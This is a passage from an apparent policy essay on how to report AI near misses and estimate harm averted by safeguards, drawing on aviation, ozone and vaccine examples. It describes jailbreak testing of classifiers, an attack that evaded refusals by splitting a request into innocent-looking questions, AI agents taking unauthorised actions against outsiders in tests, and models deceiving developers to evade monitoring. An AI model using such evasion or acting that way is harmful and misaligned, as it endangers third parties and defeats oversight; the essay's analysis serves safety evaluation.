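| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" that lead to outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
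| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only for one kind, in which a model deceives its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | Yes, for some events, such as a critical failure of controls |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

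The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

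If engineers catch a thief copying the weights, or shut down an escaped model before anyone is hurt, the developer may have nothing to report under SB 53. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would have to be reported only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the condition of death or bodily injury.

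One reasonable argument for requiring reports only when harm occurs is that chatbots refuse dangerous requests all the time, and a duty to report every refusal would overwhelm the state with trivial cases. But at the ASRS, a small group of analysts sorts thousands of reports a month and picks out the few that need action. A law could also limit the duty to events in which only one barrier was left, which would cover the caught thief but not the ordinary refusal.

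California's arrangement also differs from NASA's in that developers report to the government that may punish them, a problem the FAA avoided by turning to NASA. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs a confidential portal that members of the public can also use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties under the same law and can pass reports to other agencies. Outsiders will learn fairly little, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that Cal OES must begin issuing annual anonymised reports by January 2027.

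### Voluntary reports and a confidential system

Some near misses become public because companies choose to describe them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish threat-intelligence reports on people who tried to misuse their systems and how the company responded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past the model's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Anthropic then detected them through its monitoring, closed their accounts and warned the affected organisations.

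This report is more useful than a count of closed accounts because it identifies one barrier that failed and another that worked, though too late for some of the victims. But Anthropic decided which case to publish and what to include, and a company that publishes only its successes will look safer than it is. Security researchers also complained that the report left out the technical details they needed to verify it or look for the same attackers elsewhere.

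*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a more systematic way for outside researchers to report flaws in AI models. Researchers would fill in a standard report, companies would promise not to take legal action against those who acted in good faith, and a central body would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. Their agreement addresses the problem that United's pilots had in 1974, but it doesn't help the public judge whether the danger is real.

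A full equivalent of the ASRS would also take confidential reports from the developers' own staff. California already protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Those rules are better suited to an employee who thinks the company is doing something dangerous than to an engineer who noticed that a filter had been switched off for an hour and wants other companies to check theirs.

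AI reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Thousands of American pilots could have written a typical ASRS report, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a description of the event might be enough to identify one of them. An independent body could delay publication, combine similar cases, or send developers a technical warning before publishing. Like the FAA, it should probably refuse to protect people who break rules deliberately. Otherwise, a company could use the system to excuse a risk it had chosen to take.

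### A record of one blocked attempt

Suppose a user tries to get a chatbot to help make a dangerous toxin, and a filter stops the attempt. A useful record of this invented case might contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What the user attempted | To obtain instructions by splitting the request into 12 innocent-looking questions over two days |
| Which barrier failed | The model did not recognise the purpose and answered the first nine |
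| Which barrier stopped it | A filter that reads whole conversations blocked the tenth |
| How many barriers remained | One, a human review of suspicious accounts, which usually takes a day |
| What happened without the filter | In a closed test, the model answered questions ten and eleven and refused the twelfth |
| Likely harm otherwise | The user would have had most of the instructions, but would still have needed materials and laboratory skill. Reviewers put the chance of a usable toxin between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 |
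| What the developer changed | It trained the model on similar sequences of questions and shortened the review to two hours |

Some entries are more reliable than others. The company's logs show what the user asked and which barrier responded, and an outside reviewer could inspect them. The closed test shows that the filter prevented two more answers. The estimate of harm is much less reliable, because it depends on what the user intended and could have done next. If the estimate is kept separate, a sceptic can reject it and still accept that the model had answered nine questions it should not have.

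A reader could take the same record as proof that the safeguards are sufficient, because the filter worked and nobody was hurt. A headline such as "Filter stops toxin plot" would encourage the complacency seen in the hurricane experiments. The developer should also report that the model failed nine times and that only one slow barrier remained.

Professionals can make this mistake too. Around Washington, controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see airliners and stay clear of them. Homendy explains that because this had repeatedly worked, controllers came to expect it, which made it harder for them to notice when it failed. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight, but the crew did not know they were about to collide. The earlier encounters that ended safely were evidence that relying on pilots'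 sight could work, but also of how often two aircraft depended on it.

A list of blocked attempts has a similar weakness, since it leaves out the attempts that nobody detected. Suppose a developer reports that its filter stopped 200 attempts in a year. To estimate how many it missed, testers could send their own disguised attempts. If the filter caught all 100 of these, the formula for zero events would still allow a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, the filter would have missed about six attempts while stopping the 200. The true number could be higher if real attackers are more inventive than the testers. The developer should therefore also publish how the testers chose their attempts, without details that would help someone repeat them.

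## How can the harm that was avoided be estimated?

A near-miss report describes one event that somebody stopped. To judge whether a measure was worth its cost, people usually want to know how much harm it prevented altogether. That takes a counterfactual estimate, a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had taken the measure. The basic formula is short:

averted harm = expected harm without the measure − observed harm

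People can count the observed harm, at least roughly, but they can only estimate the expected harm. Disagreement about that estimate is a large part of why people still argue about the money spent on the millennium bug.

Suppose a city has 50 road deaths one year, puts up speed cameras, and has 30 the next. Compared with the year before, the cameras seem to have saved 20 lives. But if deaths in similar cities without cameras fell from 50 to 40 over the same period, perhaps because cars became safer, then the city could have expected about 40 deaths anyway, and the cameras saved only about 10 lives. Even that may be an overestimate if the city bought the cameras after an unusually bad year, since deaths would probably have fallen back toward their usual level without them.

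Where there is no similar city to compare, researchers need a model of how the harm comes about that is precise enough to calculate what would happen under other conditions. They have to rely almost entirely on such a model when a measure covers the whole world, because there is no unaffected group to compare.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and related chemicals, and production grew 3 per cent a year.

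In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Large losses over the poles lasted all year instead of one season. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to almost nothing within about five years. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

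Scientists have good reasons to trust this estimate. The model of the hazard rested on a link between CFCs and ozone loss that they had confirmed in the laboratory and in the atmosphere. The sudden collapse over the tropics, which looks like the most speculative result, comes from the same kind of chemical process that already opens a hole over Antarctica every year. The treaty's share of the improvement is also fairly easy to determine, because CFCs have almost no natural sources, so little besides lower production could explain a fall in the amount in the air. Paul Newman later said that ozone-depleting substances were declining as expected, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Outsiders can check the work because the journal published the referees' reports and the replies to them alongside *What would have happened to the ozone layer*.

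The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that production would have kept growing by 3 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles about every 23 years, and by 2065 it would be ten times what it was in 1987. Long before then, people would have noticed the damage and probably restricted the chemicals. The figure of 67 per cent is therefore the harm prevented compared with never acting, and the treaty prevented less than that if countries would otherwise have acted 20 years later. The figure for 2020 is more reliable because it depends on only 33 years of assumed growth.

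The treaty also kept its support after it worked, which the preparedness paradox would not predict. In 1990 its members replaced the original limits on CFCs with a complete phase-out. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Newman and colleagues published their simulation in 2009, so it cannot explain why governments tightened the rules in the 1990s.

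One likely reason is that the damage stayed visible. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the hole over Antarctica kept returning and satellites kept measuring it. The treaty also suited the companies that might have fought it, because they had substitutes to sell. Countries that stayed out faced limits on trade in the chemicals, and richer members helped poorer ones pay to switch. Richard Stolarski, one of the simulation's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well and had been naive about the politics. It is hard to say which reason mattered most, but most would have worked even if the public had never thought about the disaster it was avoiding.

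### How many lives did Covid-19 vaccines save?

Estimates can differ widely when they depend on how people would have behaved. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They adjusted the model to match each country's reported Covid-19 deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. The model gave 18.1 million deaths without vaccines in the year to 8 December 2021, compared with about 3.7 million with them. By this estimate, the vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths.

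Many countries do not register every death, so Watson and colleagues repeated the work using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level. Where a country had no such data, they used estimates from *The Economist*. This raised the estimate of deaths averted to 19.8 million. For low-income countries, the estimate rose ninefold, from about 20,000 to 180,000.

Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, arrived at only 2.5 million, although they covered almost four years. They did not simulate the epidemic. For each age group, they calculated:

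lives saved = people × share who would have caught the virus × share of infections that would have been fatal × vaccine effectiveness against death

Take a million people over 70, and suppose that 20 per cent would have caught the virus, 3 per cent of those infections would have been fatal, and the vaccine prevents 75 per cent of deaths. The vaccine then saves 4,500 lives. If 60 per cent would have caught the virus, it saves 13,500. (The 3 per cent is invented for the example.)

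| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million (reported deaths) or 19.8 million (excess deaths) | 2.5 million |
| Spread of the virus without vaccines | The same underlying trend as in the real epidemic | 20% of vaccinated people with no earlier infection would have caught it by November 2021, and everyone afterwards |
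| Effectiveness against death | Varies with the vaccines each country used | 75% at first, 50% against the later Omicron variant |
| Fatality rate | The same for a given age in every country | Mostly from studies of infections before vaccination |
| Protection of people nearby | Included | Left out |

The two studies differ more than their headline figures suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 1.4 million of their 2.5 million averted deaths to the Omicron period, which began just as the year studied by Watson and colleagues was ending. For roughly the same months, then, Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 million deaths averted and Ioannidis and colleagues 1.1 million, a thirteenfold difference.

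Vaccine effectiveness explains little of the difference. If Ioannidis and colleagues had assumed a perfect vaccine instead of 75 per cent effectiveness, their figure for those months would rise by only a third. Protection of people nearby also explains little, because Watson and colleagues attributed 79 per cent of the lives saved in their excess-death estimate to direct protection of the vaccinated. The assumed number of infections matters much more. If Ioannidis and colleagues had assumed both a perfect vaccine and that everyone would have caught the virus, their 1.1 million would become about 7 million. That is still only half of 14.4 million, so other assumptions must differ too. Ioannidis and colleagues think Watson and colleagues set fatality rates too high for elderly people. Ioannidis and colleagues also assumed that vaccination did only a fifth as much good for someone who had already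 had the virus.

The most doubtful assumption in the higher estimate is about behaviour. Countries with many vaccinated people lifted restrictions in 2021 and let the virus spread more freely. Watson and colleagues kept that trend when they removed the vaccines, so in their simulation unvaccinated people go back to offices and restaurants as if they were protected. They acknowledged that governments and the public would probably have responded differently, but did not try to predict how. Their figure therefore probably overstates how many more people would have died without vaccines. But people would have avoided some of those deaths by staying at home for longer, and neither study counts avoiding that extra time at home as a benefit of vaccination.

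The lower estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. Nobody observed the 20 per cent, and Ioannidis and colleagues allowed for anything from 10 to 40. Changing one assumption at a time gave a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million lives saved over the whole period, and changing two gave 1.0 to 6.0 million. John Ioannidis dismissed the early figures as "2021 speculations" in an interview in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, but his own calculation also depends on guesses about a world without vaccines.

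Some evidence favours a figure closer to the lower estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a study of 34 European countries and territories, which estimated that 1.6 million lives had been saved by March 2023, 60 per cent of them in the Omicron period. That leaves about 640,000 for the earlier months. Watson and colleagues estimated 4.3 million for those months in a somewhat larger group of European countries. The extra countries and the protection of people nearby seem unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

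Both studies found that the vaccines saved more than a million people, so the dispute is about the size of the benefit. Readers could easily miss this when the Washington Times (2025) reported that the new estimate was about 17 million lower than earlier ones. That figure compared Covid-19 deaths over four years with excess deaths over one year. Readers could also put too much faith in the margins of error. Watson and colleagues' range of 13.7 to 15.9 million allows for uncertainty about transmission and vaccine effectiveness within their model, but not for the possibility that people would have behaved differently without vaccines.

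### Running an AI model with and without its safeguard

A developer can give the same requests to the same AI model with and without a filter, which is the closest AI safety comes to a controlled experiment on prevention. Nobody can make the same comparison for Covid vaccines by rerunning 2021 without them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a test. A classifier here is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous material. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's training to refuse. Of these, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. Nothing else differed, so the whole reduction can be attributed to the classifiers without relying on trends or comparisons with similar cities.

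The result holds for that collection of jailbreaks, which differs from what real users send because Anthropic included many of the most effective ones it knew. People can also invent new ones. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack the system, and 339 people tried. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time, because the participants had an automatic grader that told them when they succeeded and the company did not fix weaknesses during the contest.

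A later version did better. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The filter refused only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Unlike the earlier comparison, these figures do not show how many attempts would have succeeded without the filter. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did compare answers with those of an unprotected model. No attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as that model would give.

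The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run models with safeguards switched off. It gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge, for 122 runs in total. In ten of those runs (8 per cent), an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse.

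Someone would have to repeat the challenge with those filters on to find out how much of the 8 per cent they prevent. They might make little difference, because developers design misuse filters to stop harmful users, and here no user had asked for an attack on outsiders. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such comparisons between models can show that the hazard is growing, but they don't measure how well any safeguard works.

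### From blocked requests to harm

The drop from 86 to 4.4 per cent is a reduction in successful jailbreaks. To turn it into averted harm, we need several more numbers:

averted harm = attempts × fall in the success rate × share that would have led to harm × share of users who would not get the same help elsewhere × harm per case

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot to help them commit fraud, and its filter works as well as in Anthropic's test. The filter would then stop 8,160 requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The other figures below are invented.

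| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that only the filter stopped | 8,160 | 8,160 | 8,160 |
| Share that would have led to a completed fraud | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of users who would not turn to another model | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Frauds averted | 0.8 | 41 | 734 |

The highest answer is 900 times the lowest, even though the filter performs identically in all three cases. A more precise test of the filter would not narrow that range.

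Even the number of attempts is uncertain, since a company can't count those it failed to detect. Users can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 16 would have slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a person may repeat the same mistake or learn from each refusal, so the success rate per request is a poor guide to how many people eventually get what they want.

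The share of users who turn elsewhere depends on what else is available. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best model whose weights anyone could download, trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. People can run a downloaded model without the company's filters, so a filter on a closed model may only delay some attacks by a few months. Counting every blocked request as harm permanently avoided will therefore overestimate the total.

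### Fraud and catastrophe

For common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and spam, researchers could measure most of these numbers. A developer might introduce a new fraud filter in one country six months before introducing it in a similar country, and researchers could then compare how many frauds people reported in each, as with the speed cameras. If would-be fraudsters moved to another chatbot, the number of frauds would hardly fall, so the comparison would account for substitution and researchers wouldn't need to follow individual users. They would need thousands of reported cases and some care, because users can disguise where they are and victims often stay silent. But the estimate would improve as cases accumulated, and sceptics could check it against police and bank records.

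This method doesn't work for a single catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill a million people, and a filter reduces the yearly chance of one by 95 per cent. If the chance without the filter is 1 in 100, the filter averts 9,500 deaths a year on average. If the chance is 1 in a million, it averts about one. Ten years without an attack would hardly help to show which chance is correct.

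The destruction of most of the world's ozone would have been unprecedented too, but scientists could estimate it because they had measured smaller losses and understood the chemistry well enough to calculate larger ones. Some dangers from AI may eventually become that predictable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That information is useful for modeling the hazard, and records of actual break-ins could gradually supply the rest, such as how often attackers try and how far the damage spreads.

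For human extinction caused by a misaligned AI, there are no smaller cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the chance, so any estimate of the lives a safeguard saves depends on what the estimator already believed about the danger. If a safeguard halves the risk, someone who put that risk at 10 per cent would calculate that it saves an average of 400 million of the world's eight billion people, while someone who put it at one in a million would calculate 4,000.

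## How can safety frameworks and advocates show that prevention worked?

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe will disagree about how many lives a safeguard has saved. But they can agree on more specific facts, such as what a model could do without the safeguard and what its developer predicted beforehand. A developer that wants credit for prevention has to publish those facts in a form that outsiders can check, ideally before the outcome is known.

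### Predictions published in advance

After a year without incidents, any developer can say that its safeguards worked. The claim is more credible if the developer published a conditional prediction beforehand, stating what it expected to happen with the safeguard, what it expected without it, and which result would be evidence against the danger. Such a prediction also answers the complaint that nothing could refute the warning.

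Suppose a company releases a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Its prediction might look like this, with invented figures:

| Subject | What the company publishes before release |
|---|---|
| The model without the filter | In a closed test, it completes at least 40 of 100 attacks on defended networks |
| The model with the filter | Testers who try to get around the filter complete no more than 2 of the 100 |
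| While every model this capable has a filter | Attacks that use previously unknown flaws stay within 20 per cent of last year's number |
| Once anyone can download an equally capable model without a filter | Such attacks rise by at least 50 per cent within a year |
| Result that would count against the danger | They rise by less than 20 per cent in that year |
| Result that would count against the filter | Investigators trace more than five serious attacks to the filtered model |
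| Who decides | An outside body that the company names in advance |

The prediction about downloadable models is the most useful, because people will eventually be able to see what happens without the filter. They might not have to wait long, since these models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months.

Suppose that if the danger is real, attacks have a 70 per cent chance of rising by at least 50 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of rising by less than 20 per cent. If the danger is not real, those chances are 10 and 75 per cent. Someone who initially thought the danger was as likely to be real as not should then be 88 per cent confident that it is real after a large rise, and 17 per cent after a small one.

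Anthropic's forecast about other developers' Mythos-class models had some of these elements, since it specified a time period and depended on whether the models had safeguards. But it gave no figure for the rise in attacks, so people could later dispute whether it came true.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a more precise commitment. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic described the test and said it was moderately confident of success. In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

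Outsiders can see that Anthropic set this goal in advance, but the company also judged whether it had met it. The goal was about how well Anthropic tests its filters, so meeting it is little evidence of how much harm the model would do without them.

A conditional prediction can also fail when the danger is real. For example, attacks may not rise if software makers repair most of the flaws before the downloadable model arrives. A company should say in advance how it will measure those repairs, because sceptics will rightly treat them as an excuse if it mentions them only after the prediction has failed.

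### Capability and remaining risk

An announcement that a model is safe leaves readers to guess whether the model is weak or the safeguards are strong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write two reports that separate these questions. The Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with a safeguard, and estimates the remaining risk. Staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. If OpenAI published these required results before testing, they would serve as predictions. The company promises to publish some findings for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them.

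Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the report to cover what the models can do, which mitigations are in place, and how much risk remains. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if it adds little to the total risk because other developers have similar models. Without that promise, Anthropic could truthfully say that its model made little difference, and readers might conclude that the danger was small.

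The August Risk Report divides Anthropic's argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. Another is that if such misalignment does exist, mitigation is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. By stating these claims separately, Anthropic has already indicated that if no catastrophe of this kind occurs, the main reason will probably be that its models were not misaligned in this way, so it could not fairly give most of the credit to its safeguards.

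These estimates are mostly in words, which makes them hard to check. One reader may take a "low" risk to mean 1 in 100 for each six-month period, and another 1 in 100,000. Over ten years, the first adds up to an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe and the second to 0.02 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would be compatible with either, but if the company gave a range of numbers, readers would at least know what it believed.

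### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The writer of a safety case starts with a conclusion, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then point to the claim they think is wrong.

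This structure also shows how much depends on each claim. If a conclusion requires five independent claims to all be true, and each is 95 per cent certain, the conclusion is only 77 per cent certain. If either of two independent barriers would be enough, and each works 95 per cent of the time, both will fail once in 400 times.

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI and noted that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably impossible. The aim was a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

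OpenAI went further after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

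The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of OpenAI's recommended practices. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. The records would be especially useful for showing prevention, because investigators could reconstruct what an agent was doing when it was stopped. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of the model by employees or customers.

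According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. A record of serious attempts that failed is much better evidence that a barrier works than a month without any attempts.

A safety case can become a formality, though. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the most important dangers. Many of them had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork when they should have used it to test that assumption.

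One protection against this is to have someone argue the opposite case. Anthropic says it will put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. A developer could go further by paying an outside team to write that case and publishing it next to the developer's own.

### Who checks the developers?

The companies write these documents about themselves, so readers need some reason to believe them. One proposal is to embed independent evaluators in a company, with access similar to an employee's. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei wants legislation to require this, along with audits. OpenAI has also said it would support such evaluators. They could see whether a safeguard was running on a given day and might hear about a failed test that never appeared in a report. But they would depend on the company's cooperation and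 might come to share their colleagues' assumptions.

California, like Illinois, has legislated on outside audits. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the governor signed two bills in September 2026 that set up a framework for independently evaluating and auditing AI systems. The voluntary White House accord also provides for an external auditor.

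Anthropic's rules show how the details of a review affect its usefulness. Reviewers of its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their disagreements within 30 days. However, the policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one.

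Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures. The review doesn't assess outcomes, so a company with weak safeguards could pass by completing every step.

Reviewers can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. The public learns more from such a review than from a simple endorsement.

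OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed testing each other's models. Each would get access to the other's commercial products to look for weaknesses (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). A rival has a good reason to look hard, but commercial products have their safeguards on. The tests could therefore show that the safeguards hold, but not what the models could do without them.

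These reviewers can confirm that the model had a dangerous ability, that the safeguard was in use, and that it blocked the attempts in the record. They can't confirm that a disaster would otherwise have happened, so an honest audit would not claim that.

### When should a developer relax a safeguard?

If a company strengthens its filters after an attack but leaves them unchanged after a year without one, its safeguards can only become stricter. Sceptics can then fairly say that the company responds to evidence of danger and ignores evidence of safety. The company will also keep any safeguards it added in response to false alarms. If three of its ten safeguards are of this kind, they will keep blocking harmless questions, and users may become suspicious of the other seven.

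The leading developers' frameworks all allow for change, but they say little about what evidence would justify relaxing a safeguard:

| Developer | Provision for change | Advance test for relaxing a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises equally or more robust measures against known chemical and biological weapons over time, and reports changes in its practices | No |
| OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | Yes, but it depends on what rivals do |
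| Google DeepMind | Expects to revise its framework as understanding improves | No specific test in the version of September 2025 |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and refine their evaluations. But these policies lack a clear way for a company to conclude that a danger was smaller than it had thought.

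OpenAI's rule applies only if the company can rigorously confirm what its rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but the rule is a response to competition, so OpenAI could use it even while believing that the danger was greater than ever.

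OpenAI has also stopped tracking some risks under the framework. In April 2025 it removed persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The change did not mean that persuasion had proved harmless, although a headline about a dropped risk could give that impression. Fortune (2025) reports that the new framework divided experts. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* gives its reasons), so it could add a rule based on evidence.

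Anthropic has relaxed its rules several times and given its reasons in a public changelog. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protections, because it had decided that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require them. This is a good example of a developer admitting that it had been too cautious. But Anthropic had not said beforehand what would change its mind, so critics could suspect that convenience influenced the decision.

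Anthropic gave a different reason for its most important retreat, from the pledge to pause. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A company that loosens a rule because of its rivals should say so plainly, or the public may conclude that the danger has passed.

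A better rule would name the evidence in advance. For a filter on one kind of biology question, it might read:

1. Two trials, each large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, find no benefit from the unfiltered model.
2. An outside reviewer agrees that the tasks covered the danger the filter was meant to prevent.
3. The company removes the filter for vetted researchers first, and for everyone else after three months without signs of misuse.
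4. It restores the filter within a day if a new test or an attempted attack shows that the conclusion was wrong.

A period without incidents would not meet these conditions on its own, since the filter could be the reason there were none. The rule works only for measures that a company can restore, so the company should demand stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights, which it cannot undo.

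OpenAI may be moving towards rules of this kind for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan for shared limits on AI capability that would change as confidence in safety improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold. The plan does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

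### Credit claimed by people who profit from it

A company that says it has contained a dangerous model is also telling customers that the model is powerful and telling investors that its managers act responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them more reason to make such claims.

Self-interest makes a claim weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a company would announce a success 90 per cent of the time when its safeguard had prevented harm, and 80 per cent of the time when it had not. An undecided reader who hears the announcement should become only 53 per cent confident that the safeguard prevented harm. Suppose an auditor would confirm the success in 70 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of false ones. An undecided reader who hears the auditor's confirmation instead should become 88 per cent confident.

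Decisions that cost a company money are somewhat more convincing than announcements. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, which is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. The delay is evidence that he takes the danger seriously, though it can't show that he is right. The 18,000 fixes are weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how many of the issues an attacker could have used.

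A company's sacrifices do not settle arguments about its motives. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Calvin's own list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later walked the letter back. Such corrections make readers doubt a company's next reassurance. Readers would likewise doubt a developer's next reassurance if it claimed to have averted a catastrophe and an auditor found that it had only blocked a question.

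The safest practice is to claim no more success than the evidence supports. A company can say that its filter blocked 200 requests and that the unfiltered model would have answered 150 of them. It should add that it doesn't know how many of those answers would have led to harm. This is less impressive than claiming to have stopped 200 attacks, but a sceptic who checks the records will find it accurate.

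### What advocates can do

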